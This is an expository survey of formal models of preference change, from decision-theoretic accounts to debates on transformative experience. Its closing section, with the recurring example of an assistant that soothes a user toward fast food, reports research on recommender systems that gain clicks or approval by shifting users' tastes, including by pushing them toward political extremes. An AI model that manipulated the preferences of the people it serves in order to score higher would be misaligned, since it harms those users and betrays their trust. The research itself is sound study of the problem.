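The equations don't help the diner, because her three restaurants are themselves the possibilities A₁, A₂ and A₃, so the modeller has to supply new desirabilities for them before the calculation can start. The diner knows only that she now prefers Chinese to Afghan. All three rankings in the restaurant table fit that preference, and Bradley's model gives her no reason to choose one over another. With four restaurants there would be 12 possible rankings, and with the 23 dishes at Grüne-Yanoff's favourite lunch place there would be more than 10²².

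Grüne-Yanoff tried two ways of adding a rule of least change to Bradley's model. The first counts the alternatives whose desirability changes. This works for three restaurants, but with four, dropping the favourite to last place counts as a minimal change because only one desirability changes, even though three comparisons reverse. The second adds up the sizes of the changes in desirability. With three restaurants evenly spaced in desirability, the complete reversal counts as no bigger a change than the other two rankings.

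He concluded that Hansson's model provides better guidance in such cases, and that Bradley's needs a separate account of how one changed preference affects the rest. He acknowledged that his comparison leaves out most of what Bradley designed the model to do. Hansson's model cannot extend Ana's new dislike of hill walking to her feelings about the café, because that connection depends on probabilities. Hansson's rule is probably the better choice for a modeller who knows only a person's preference ranking, but one who also knows the person's beliefs can use Bradley's.

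### Reasons that gain or lose their hold

Neither model explains why the diner stopped liking Afghan food. In one of the earliest formal accounts of a cause, Cohen and Axelrod (1984) proposed that surprise leads people to revise their preferences. In their model, an agent acts on a policy, observes the results, updates its beliefs and preferences, and adjusts the policy. Strohmaier and Messerli report that, across a wide range of settings, this agent achieved higher output than one with fixed preferences.

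Dietrich and List proposed a different cause of preference change: a change in the properties that motivate a person. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), they argued that people rank alternatives by the properties that motivate them at the time. They applied this idea to preference change in *Where do preferences come from?* (first drafted in 2010, published in 2013). Someone who has suffered from gallstones, for instance, may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it is rich.

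The model has two parts. The motivational state, M, is the set of properties that currently motivate the person. The weighing relation, written ≥, ranks combinations of properties and stays fixed. A person in state M likes x at least as much as y exactly when the motivating properties of x rank at least as high as those of y:

$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P\in M: x \text{ has } P\}\ \ge\ \{P\in M: y \text{ has } P\}$$

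Strohmaier and Messerli apply this to a student choosing a degree. Medicine has a great professor, physics has a lot of mathematics, and biology has neither. The student's weighing relation puts both properties together first, then a great professor alone, then mathematics alone, then neither.

| What motivates the student | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine, physics, biology |
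| Professor only | Medicine, then physics and biology tied |
| Mathematics only | Physics, then medicine and biology tied |
| Neither | All three tied |

If the student stops caring who teaches the course, the student comes to prefer physics to medicine. The student has learned nothing new about either degree, and the weighing relation has not changed.

Dietrich and List proved that a person fits this model if their preferences obey two conditions. The person must be indifferent between alternatives that have the same motivating properties. And if a new property starts to motivate them, this must not affect their preference between two alternatives that both lack it. For example, a student who begins to care about mathematics should not change their mind about medicine and biology, since neither has much of it. (The proof also assumes that if two motivational states are possible, so is the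 state made up of whatever they have in common.)

Dietrich and List argue that the model makes testable predictions once the theorist commits to further assumptions. Without them, it might seem able to explain any behaviour, because a theorist can always say that some other property became salient. For example, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, their ranking can have at most eight levels, because three properties combine in only eight ways. For a complete test, the theorist would specify which motivational states are possible, which situations produce each state, and how the person weighs the properties.

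Linking motivation to situations also gives another explanation of precommitment. A man trying to stop drinking may stay out of a bar because he expects the attractions of wine to motivate him once he is inside. Here the cause is the place, whereas Strotz explained similar behaviour by how soon a reward would come.

### What a fixed weighing leaves out

Stigler and Becker held tastes fixed, and Dietrich and List's model has a similar limit because it holds the weighing relation fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student whose weighing relation ranks every combination of properties that includes mathematics below having neither property. Such a student will never prefer physics to medicine, whatever they pay attention to. But people who hate mathematics sometimes come to love it. To explain this, the model would need an account of how the weighing itself changes, which Dietrich and List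 do not provide.

Strohmaier and Messerli also doubt that the model describes fundamental preference change. The student's ranking of degrees follows from the weighing relation and the motivational state, much as Ana's ranking of plans followed from her tastes and the forecast. On this view, the student's most basic preferences are about combinations of properties and never change.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that the theory doesn't explain what makes a property count as motivating. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you like the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup motivates you predicts the same choice. We could decide that a property counts only if it is your reason, but then the model takes reasons for granted and cannot explain them. More choices,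 such as coffee in a blue cup, would help distinguish the two explanations, but outside an experiment the relevant properties often occur together.

### Commitment and the intensity of an experience

Strohmaier and Messerli wanted to explain why the same experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. In their example, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die. They already knew that patients die, so neither learns anything relevant. Doyle switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine.

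Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that the students differ in commitment, meaning how resistant a preference is to being changed by experience. Commitment is separate from strength. A fickle lover can intensely want one person on Monday and another on Wednesday. Most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but it might take a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

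In their model, an experience e suggests one or more new preferences and has an intensity I(e). Let P be the set of preferences the person holds now, C the rational rankings that include the suggested preferences, and c(R) the person's commitment to preference R. The person finds the ranking Q in C that would require giving up the least commitment, and adopts it only if the experience is intense enough:

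$$I(e) > \min_{Q\in C}\ \sum_{R\in P\setminus Q} c(R)$$

The patient's death counts in favor of preferring physics to medicine, with an intensity of 7. Doyle changes his mind because his commitment to medicine over physics is only 6, while Paris keeps her preference because her commitment is 8.

Related preferences can make each other harder to reverse. Suppose Doyle had also ranked biology between medicine and physics, with a commitment of 3 to medicine over biology and 2 to biology over physics. To put physics above medicine, he would also have to give up one of these two preferences. Giving up the weaker one would bring the total commitment lost to 6 + 2 = 8, so an intensity of 7 would no longer be enough. If every commitment were equal, finding the ranking that loses the least commitment would work like Hansson's rule, except that Hansson assumes a change has occurred, whereas here it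 may not.

The numbers 6, 7 and 8 are hard to measure. Intensity and commitment can be compared only if they share a scale, and that scale must work across people if Doyle and Paris are to count as having had the same experience. Replacing the numbers with "high", "medium" and "low" would still require both comparisons. A researcher would also need to measure intensity without looking at whether the person's preferences changed. If the only evidence that Doyle's commitment is below 7 is that he left medicine, the model redescribes his decision without explaining it.

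Strohmaier and Messerli suggest measuring intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and they accept that whether commitments of this kind govern how preferences change is still an open question. Their measure probably works better for a patient's death than for a good argument, which can change someone's mind without being very pleasant or unpleasant.

### Choosing an outlook

The commitment model treats experiences as things that happen to people. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri et al., 2021) instead models people as partly choosing the worldview from which they judge their lives. Elster's character planning is a similar idea, though he did not express it mathematically.

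In each period a person acts on their present outlook and chooses one for the next period. They judge a future outcome x partly by the outlook they would then have and partly by the one they have now:

$$(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{new}}(x)+\lambda\,u_{\text{now}}(x)$$

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how rigid a person is. Bernheim and colleagues call the opposite trait mindset flexibility.

Suppose Sam can be ambitious or relaxed about work. With an ambitious outlook, long hours have a utility of 6 and short hours 2. With a relaxed one, long hours have a utility of 3 and short hours 10. If Sam stays ambitious and works long hours, each future period is worth 6. Becoming relaxed and working short hours is worth 10(1 − λ) + 2λ, where λ is the weight Sam gives to the current, ambitious outlook. This comes to 7.6 if λ is 0.3 and 4.4 if λ is 0.7. Sam therefore becomes relaxed at the lower,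 more flexible value but stays ambitious at the higher, more rigid one, despite being happier relaxed by a relaxed person's standards. Bernheim and colleagues prove that a sufficiently rigid person can keep an outlook permanently in this way.

Outlooks can also be mixed. If λ is 0.7, Sam becomes completely relaxed after starting out 75 per cent ambitious and 25 per cent relaxed, but completely ambitious after starting out 85 per cent ambitious. Two people with similar outlooks can therefore end up at opposite extremes even if the same things happen to them.

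If one outlook makes a person happier whatever they do, the two-outlook version of the model instead predicts that everyone eventually adopts it, even very rigid people. Those who start far from it move in steps. At first they behave as before but enjoy what they do more, and their behaviour changes only at the end. An intermediate outlook can similarly lead a person to one they would otherwise have resisted for a long time.

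Bernheim and colleagues also show that people who expect each new outlook to be permanent will not cycle between outlooks. Such a person changes both outlook and behaviour only if the new life, judged by the new outlook, is worth more than the old life was, judged by the old one. Each switch therefore raises the value they place on their life, so with a finite number of outlooks they must eventually stop switching. The argument is similar to von Weizsäcker's short proof about moving between cities, and it too depends on comparing utilities across different tastes.

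Most people can't become relaxed simply by deciding to. But they can choose their friends, what they read and whether to go to church, and these choices may influence their outlook. The theory fits such cases better than it fits Doyle, who did not choose to see a patient die.

### What would reveal an induced change

Alice asked her assistant to help her eat well. Suppose that after a year of soothing conversations she prefers fast food. The change is reasoned if it depends on considerations that she takes to favour fast food. It is induced if the conversations would have changed her preference whether or not there were any such considerations. Different observations would help distinguish reasoned from induced change under each model.

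| Model | What an observer would need | What this could show |
|---|---|---|
| Hansson | Her full ranking before and after, and which preference changed first | Whether more changed than consistency required |
| Bradley | Her probabilities and desirabilities before and after | How much of the change came from beliefs and how much from tastes |
| Dietrich and List | Her choices in several situations, what motivated her in each, and a standard for what should | Whether she holds the preference for good reasons |
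| Strohmaier and Messerli | Her commitments beforehand and the intensity of each conversation | Whether the conversations were intense enough to explain the change |
| Bernheim and colleagues | The outlooks open to her, her rigidity, and what she expected | Whether she would have chosen the new outlook |

Hansson's model helps least, because a good argument and a manipulative one can produce the same new ranking. Bradley's model would show whether Alice now thinks fast food is less harmful than she used to. But his equations don't distinguish a belief that comes from a medical study from one that comes from a false reassurance, so the observer would also have to check where her beliefs came from and whether they are true.

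Dietrich and List's model suggests a practical test. If the assistant has talked about taste and comfort for a year and never mentioned health, someone could bring health up again. If Alice's old preference returns, the conversations probably changed what she was paying attention to, not how she weighs health against pleasure. The test doesn't show which preference she should act on. For that, Dietrich and List compare the properties that motivate a person with the properties that ought to, and those that ought to have to come from an ethical theory or from the person.

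Gentle persuasion is a problem for the commitment model, which compares one experience at a time with the commitments at stake. A hundred mild conversations, none intense enough on its own, should therefore leave Alice's preference unchanged. If her preference has changed, either the effects of the conversations added up or the conversations weakened her commitment. Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what determines commitment.

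In the theory of chosen preferences, Alice might have taken every step willingly because each new outlook seemed a little better than the last. But if the assistant suggested the steps, it may have led her to an outlook she would have refused if offered it at the start. The equations are the same whether she found the intermediate outlooks herself or the assistant supplied them, so to tell these cases apart, an observer would also need a record of what the assistant suggested and when.

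## 2006 onwards: choosing an experience that will change you

In the theory of chosen preferences, Sam could compare life with an ambitious outlook and life with a relaxed one before adopting either. People who are thinking of having a child, changing their religion or leaving their country for good often can't do that. They expect the experience to change what they want, but they don't know how, or what life will seem like to them afterwards. Since 2006, philosophers have debated whether anyone can make such a choice rationally, and whether it should depend on what the person wants now or on what they will want later.

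### Decisions too big for the usual rules

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In a very small decision, in her sense, a person has no reason to favour any option, as when taking one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. Very big decisions change the person who makes them.

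Ullmann-Margalit called making a big decision "opting". *Opting*, a mid-1980s version of the paper, gives it four features. The choice is likely to change the core of what the person believes and wants. It is irreversible, or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person knows both of these things when they choose. Afterwards, they continue to judge how their life has gone against the option they rejected. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. She used "converting" for people who feel that they have no choice, and "drifting" for people who take a series of small steps without noticing where they lead, as some people do before a marriage or a drug addiction.

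An ordinary choice is rational if it is the best way for a person to get what they want, given what they believe. Opting changes both the person's wants and their beliefs, so they will later judge their actions by a standard they don't yet have. Richard Jeffrey had a rule, which Bradley later extended, for working out how a change in a few attitudes affects the rest. Ullmann-Margalit thought Jeffrey's rule would not help here, because too many attitudes would change at once.

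She did not conclude that people who opt are mad. She thought it reasonable to break the decision into smaller, reversible steps where possible, for example by living with someone before marrying them, or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. This lets people try the new life, but it may also start to change what they want, just as small steps led Pollak's smoker to three packs a day.

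Ullmann-Margalit had also heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He had not wanted to acquire his new preferences, but he approved of them once he had them. She asked who was entitled to judge whether he had chosen rightly, and left the question open.

### Paul's argument about parenthood

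The man in this story knew what he would turn into. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) made such choices a major topic in philosophy by arguing that people usually can't know this. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) applies the argument to a couple who can have a child and are deciding whether they want one. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The couple choose by comparing what it would be like for them to have a child with what it would be like not to.
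2. To do this rationally, they need at least a rough value for each outcome.
3. The value of having a child depends largely on what it is like for them.
4. They cannot know what it is like until they have one.
5. So they have no acceptable value to put on having a child, and they cannot rationally choose either way on this basis.

Paul supports the fourth step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything science can teach about colour but has never seen any. When she first sees red, she learns what seeing it is like. She could not have known beforehand whether it would delight or frighten her. Paul thinks prospective parents are in Mary's position, because they have never held a newborn child of their own and nothing else they have done is similar enough to show them what it will be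 like.

She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches something that the person could not have learned without it. Having a child does this, and so does tasting Vegemite for the first time. Having a child is usually personally transformative as well, because it changes the parent's core preferences. A transformative experience does both. The couple therefore can't tell how life with a child will seem to them, and by the time they find out, they will probably be judging it by different preferences.

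Some rules for rational choice don't require probabilities. A cautious person can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however likely that outcome is. Paul replies that even this rule requires assigning values to the outcomes. Someone choosing between marmalade and Vegemite can list "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome, but if they have never tasted it, they don't know how intense the disgust would be. This reply seems too strong. If they know they like marmalade, they can tell that disgusting Vegemite would be worse, so the cautious choice is marmalade.

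In *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, Paul (2012) also limits her criticism to our ordinary idea of how to make life-changing decisions. She says that decision theory can handle these decisions if people make them in some other way. Farmers who had children because they needed more workers were not making the mistake she describes. But she accepts the harsh consequence that if someone cannot have a child and grieves because of what they believe they are missing, their grief is not rational, though she adds that it is not wrong or blameworthy either.

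### Learning from people who have done it

*My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, makes three objections: many people have helped look after a younger brother or a niece, parents considering a second child already know what having the first was like, and people are similar enough to learn a lot about their own future from those who are older.

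Paul can accept the point about second children, because her argument concerns the first. She denies that looking after a niece is similar enough to parenthood, partly because it does not bring the hormonal changes that new parents go through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Harman disagreed with Paul on this, arguing that caring for a much younger sibling can give someone evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answered that Harman might indeed have known, in which case becoming a parent would not have been transformative for her. This reply is consistent with Paul's definition, but leaves unclear how many prospective parents her argument applies to.

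A stronger reply is that we may be able to learn from other people how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It would still be rational to look inside.

Reports from parents are less uniform. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives, though she admits that the findings are mixed. She imagines that Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, decides against having one purely because of such data. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally's own feelings play no part in the decision. But Paul also thinks Sally would have no evidence for insisting that she will be one of the happy exceptions.

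The philosopher Sarah Moss gives another reason to be careful with averages. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural cannot conclude that her own chance of describing it that way is a half. Prospective parents may not know which of their traits affect their chances in this way.

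But patients deciding whether to have an operation face the same difficulty, and we don't call them irrational for going by the best figures available. Sally also doesn't have to choose between her feelings and the data, because a lifelong wish for a child may itself be evidence about how she would take to parenthood. Mathony and Messerli found that people were no worse at predicting their future happiness before transformative experiences than before other kinds. If that is right, imagination is an unreliable guide to parenthood, but no more so than to many ordinary choices.

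### Uncertainty about one's own utilities

The couple could also treat their future feelings as one more thing they are unsure of, like the weather on Ana's walk. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which came out as a book in 2019, calls this the fine-graining response. Suppose the couple value a life without children at 5. From what other parents have told them, they think there is a 70 per cent chance that parenthood will be worth 8 to them and a 30 per cent chance that it will be worth 1. Its expected utility is then

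$$0.7\times 8+0.3\times 1=5.9$$

so they should have a child. They don't need to know what an 8 feels like. They do need probabilities that fit people like them, which is where Moss's warning applies. They also need to know that one parent's 8 means the same as another's, and Isaacs objected that standard utilities do not allow this comparison.

Sometimes the couple can decide without estimating what having a child will be like. Reuter and Messerli proposed a model in which people weigh several criteria, one of which is what the experience will be like. Suppose that criterion counts for 30 per cent of the decision. Of the other 70, considerations worth 55 favour having a child and considerations worth 15 count against it. Even if the experience turned out entirely bad, the total against would be only 45, so the couple can choose to have a child. A couple who gave the experience more than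 half the weight could not use this method. Paul and two colleagues suspect, plausibly, that people give the experience a low weight because they find it hard to evaluate.

Paul's deeper objection is that such choices would not be authentic. She thinks people should make their most personal decisions by imagining the life in question from the inside, and a calculation based on other people's reports skips that step. Many people share the feeling. But the objection is about whether the choice is really the couple's own, and a couple could accept it and still think the calculation is rational.

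### Choosing to discover, or to aspire

Paul's own solution is for the couple to ask whether they want to find out what being parents is like and who they would become, since they cannot say how much they would enjoy parenthood. If they value that discovery enough, they can rationally have a child for its sake, whatever the experience turns out to be like. They can also rationally decline if they prefer the life they know.

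Curiosity seems a poor reason to have a child, who will have to live with the result. Paul could reply that self-interest is no better a reason, so this objection is moral and doesn't show that people choose irrationally. Agnes Callard argued in 2018 that the proposal also gives people no way to rank one discovery above another. Someone deciding whether to become a doctor or a monk would discover something either way.

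Callard thinks people can work towards values they do not yet hold. A beginner who wants to appreciate fine wine can't yet taste what a connoisseur tastes, but has a vague idea that there is something to appreciate. Callard thinks that is reason enough to start. She calls such reasons proleptic, meaning they are provisional and anticipate a good the person only partly understands. She also thinks becoming a parent is less abrupt than Paul makes it sound, because many people spend years thinking and learning about it first.

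This account fits a long apprenticeship better than a sudden change. It also treats the learner's new values as more than a side effect, whereas Stigler and Becker would say that the wine drinker had only become better at satisfying an old taste. But a vague idea of something good can be mistaken. Someone who sets out to acquire a refined taste may acquire a drinking habit instead, and for the first few months they might not be able to tell which is happening.

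### Past desires and future desires

Even if the couple know exactly what they would come to want as parents, they still have to decide how far to be guided by it. Isaacs thinks the answer is easy: they should do whatever is best by their present beliefs and utilities. This assumes that they have settled preferences, and McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, question whether people facing such choices have any. Following this rule can also lead to odd choices. Pettigrew imagines Erik, who loves roller coasters today but will probably hate them by the time he is ninety. For an extra £50 now, his pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at that age. Unless Erik cares now about what he will enjoy at ninety, he should pay under this rule.

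Relying on future preferences alone is no better. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove the risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't have a different one. Almost everyone would still tell her to wait.

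Derek Parfit had asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) what happens if we try to be neutral between all the times of our lives. Neutrality seems to require us to count past desires as well as future ones. Some past desires, such as a craving for ice cream, cause no trouble, because we wanted them satisfied only while they lasted. Other desires don't have that condition. Pettigrew's Blandine, for example, wanted for years to be a musician, but has lost all interest and committed herself to physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Few people would tell her to join the band for the sake of her younger self. But Parfit asked why, if we may ignore desires we no longer have, we must take account of desires we do not have yet.

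He thought the problem was sharpest when desires rest on ideals. He described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune in land and fears that by then he will have lost his ideals. The young man arranges to give the land away in a document that only his wife can revoke, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If the older man asks her to revoke it, she is in much the same position as Alice's assistant. She might think it fair to treat both men's wishes equally, but the younger man would see that as helping to defeat what he believes is right.

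Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) deals with people who will regret whatever they choose. Someone may know that they will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they stay single. Bykvist argued that what matters is how they would feel about each life while leading it, not how they would feel about it while leading the other. The table gives some possible numbers.

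| | Utility of marriage | Utility of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | 6 | 8 |
| If they stay single | 7 | 3 |

Bykvist would compare the 6 with the 3, so on his proposal this person should marry, even though they will then wish they were single. The proposal gives an answer where asking "which would I prefer afterwards?" does not. But it gives no weight to what the person wants before choosing, so the young Russian's ideals would not count.

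### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew says that Bykvist's paper comes closest to what he was trying to do. He had spent over a decade wondering whether to adopt a child, and had watched friends come to value time with their children above time with him and others. He concluded that he should think of himself as a collective made up of past, present and future selves, and choose on behalf of them all. His rule gives an option a the value

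$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P_a(s)\sum_{i}\alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}$$

Here s is a way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop, and P_a(s) is the probability of s if they choose a, according to their current beliefs. U_{s,i} is the utility that self i assigns to s, and α_{s,i} is the weight given to that self. For each s, the weights add up to 1.

His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than making her own decisions. Police work involves very little independent decision-making, so she would find it frustrating with her current values. But people's values often adapt to their jobs, and she expects that police training would make her value conformity more. Conservation work would leave her values as they are.

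| | Past Aneri | Present Aneri | Future Aneri in that job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Conservation is worth 5 whatever the weights. Police work is worth 3 plus 7 times the weight given to future Aneri, so it is the better choice if that weight is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Weights (past, present, future) | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
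| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 5.8 | 5 | Police |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5.3 | 5 | Police |

Aneri may also doubt that police training will change her. If it doesn't, future Aneri will value the job at only 3. With equal weights, she should join the police only if the chance that training will change her is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

If Aneri joined the police, her future self would value conservation work at only 1. The rule ignores this figure, just as Bykvist ignored how people feel about lives they don't lead. Pettigrew also prefers adding up utilities to counting votes. A person's preferences rest on their utilities and beliefs, and he thinks we should combine those before combining the preferences themselves. Conservation would win a vote among Aneri's past, present and police-officer selves by two to one, however much the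 police officer loved her work.

The answer can depend on how finely the person describes the outcomes. If living with the child would change which kind of child the parent prefers, "becoming a parent" may receive a different total from "becoming the parent of a shy child" and "becoming the parent of an outgoing child" taken together. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about. This solves the problem in principle, but someone who cannot foresee their future values cannot write that description.

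Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's rule treats future selves as third parties, when the difficulty was how to see such a changed person as oneself. Pettigrew does ask people to see themselves as a group, so the strength of the objection depends on whether one accepts that picture of a person.

### Putting different selves on one scale

The weighted sum makes sense only if all of Aneri's selves use the same scale. Pettigrew measures the utilities of a single self by the risks she would take. Suppose we give her worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 100. If she is indifferent between a job and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the job has a utility of 60. But 0 and 100 are arbitrary, so this method doesn't ensure that different selves share a scale, and averaging their utilities could be like averaging temperatures in Celsius with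 temperatures in Fahrenheit.

The result can depend on the choice of scale. If we multiply all of the police officer's utilities by 0.4, her preferences stay the same, even between gambles. But she now assigns police work a utility of 4, so no set of weights can raise its total to the 5 that conservation gets.

Economists face the same problem when they compare different people. John Harsanyi suggested that someone who knows two people well can imagine being each of them and judge whether it would be better to be the first person in one situation or the second in another. To use this method, Aneri would have to imagine being a police officer with different values, but Paul says people cannot do this before a transformative experience.

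Another method sets every self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 on his scale and raises the value of everything else, so a lemon ice cream becomes more valuable to him every time he thinks of something worse. It is hard to believe that this makes his life better.

Pettigrew's own solution matches intervals on one self's scale with intervals on another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether any such method succeeds. It cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as a sign of how difficult the comparisons are. Rough comparisons may be enough when one option is far ahead. They would not be enough for Aneri, because her future self is estimated to value police work at 10, and with equal weights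 it wins only if that value is above 9.

### Justifying the weights

Even with a common scale, Aneri's decision depends on whether she gives her future self a weight above or below 2/7. Pettigrew thinks rationality alone rules out very few sets of weights, but he offers considerations that make some more reasonable than others.

A past self may deserve some weight because of its sacrifices. If Aneri worked for years to qualify for conservation work and now benefits from it, she may owe something to that past self. For future selves, Pettigrew draws on Parfit's idea that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and beliefs. These connections usually weaken with time, so a distant self can reasonably count for less. A self also counts for more if its values are close to the person's present ones.

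Strotz showed that weights which depend on distance from the present can lead people to abandon their own plans. Someone who knew this could sell them a plan and later charge them to get out of it. Pettigrew accepts this risk but denies that being open to such exploitation makes a person irrational.

Another worry is that a debt to one's past self brings a moral judgement into what was meant to be a theory of rational choice. Two people with Aneri's utilities could weigh that debt differently and choose different careers without either violating Pettigrew's rule. That may be the right result, but it means the rule is better at showing what a decision depends on than at settling it.

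### The reward for becoming easy to please

A weighted sum of utilities rises if a future self gets more of what it wants, but also if that self comes to want whatever it gets. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose a warehouse offers Aneri dull work that she now values at 0, and training so effective that she would come to adore the work and value it at 60. The job is then worth 60 times the weight she gives her future self. It beats conservation if that weight is above 1/12, so she could give her future self very little weight and still have to take the job.

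Pettigrew answers by giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present ones. The warehouse worker's values are very unlike Aneri's, so the worker's weight might fall to 1/20. The job is then worth only 3, and Aneri turns it down. But a course that raised the worker's enthusiasm to 120 would bring the total back to 6, unless the worker's weight fell further. The answer therefore works only if the weight shrinks at least as fast as the enthusiasm grows, or if there is a limit to how much anyone can value anything.

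Giving less weight to unfamiliar values also penalises changes that people want. Pettigrew describes Giang, who takes everything seriously and cannot see the value of frivolity, but would like to be a little less serious and could become so by spending more time with his friend Gail. Giang's present values count against the person he hopes to become. Aneri, by contrast, might be horrified at the thought of coming to adore the warehouse. To separate these cases, the weights would have to take account of meta-preferences as well as similarity. But meta-preferences can change too, as they did for the man who became a boring father, and Pettigrew points out that the person must then decide which meta-preferences to follow.

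The same difficulty arises when someone else influences the choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which steer people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another, provided that the people nudged would themselves judge the result to be better. Paul and Sunstein later noted that a nudge into a transformative experience can pass this test merely because it changed the values of the person judging it. Pettigrew proposes using the weighted sum instead, which counts the person's values from both before and after the nudge. For the warehouse, this would mean giving some weight to the value of 0 that Aneri placed on the job before taking the course. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) extends the discussion to autonomy.

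## From 2019: systems that score higher by changing their users

The warehouse in Aneri's case designed a course to make people love dull work. A recommender system, the software that picks what people see in a news feed or video app, can also change what people like, without anyone planning it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of this in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A system that is rewarded for clicks can get more of them by giving people what they like, but also by making their tastes more predictable.

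### Two ways to get more clicks

Suppose an app shows Maya one video a day for 30 days and earns a reward of 1 for each click. If it picks gardening videos at random, she clicks on half of them. If it learns which kinds of garden she likes, she clicks on 60 per cent. She clicks on only 40 per cent of political rants at first, but after ten days of seeing nothing else, she likes them more and clicks on 80 per cent.

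| Plan | Expected clicks, first 10 days | Expected clicks, next 20 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random gardening videos | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Gardening videos that suit her | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Political rants | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Choosing better gardening videos serves Maya, while the rants change her. The reward counts only clicks, so over 30 days the rants win. A system can arrive at this plan in three steps:

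1. In training, it tries many sequences of videos on many users.
2. Some sequences happen to change what users like, and those users later click more.
3. Training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever came before the extra clicks.

The system never needs a concept of a preference. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy involves changing the person's preferences. The 30-day objective creates one here, but a ten-day objective would not, because the rants get fewer clicks at first. The 30-day objective would not create one either if better gardening videos could raise Maya's click rate to 70 per cent, or 21 clicks in total. A reward for approval works the same way, which is how Alice's assistant came to soothe her worries about her health.

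### Systems that look only one step ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that rewarding a system only for the immediate click can fail to stop it from changing its users. This remedy is meant to ensure that the system gains nothing from what a changed user does later.

In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its present reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a whole point. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up present reward to improve later conditions, such as showing rants to Maya. An agent that learns only from its present reward should always defect, and with ordinary training the agents almost always did.

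The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still ignored the future, but the procedure copied those that happened to cooperate because they were already collecting the benefits when it compared them. Even without copying, agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated most of the time in three of five runs.

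Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. They assumed that people become more interested in whatever topic they see, and that people who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained this way changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The simulation assumed that interests change, so the researchers found only that the training method increased the change.

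One attempted fix was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that changed its users would not be there to benefit. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most versions of the first test but did not work in the news simulation.

### Simulated users pushed to extremes

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a system that plans ahead would discover a manipulative strategy by itself. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on research into social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side make people keener on their own side.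 They capped the chance of a click at 75 per cent.

Suppose seven right-wing articles are enough to bring this user to the cap. Showing those seven first and then 23 left-wing articles would earn about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing articles.

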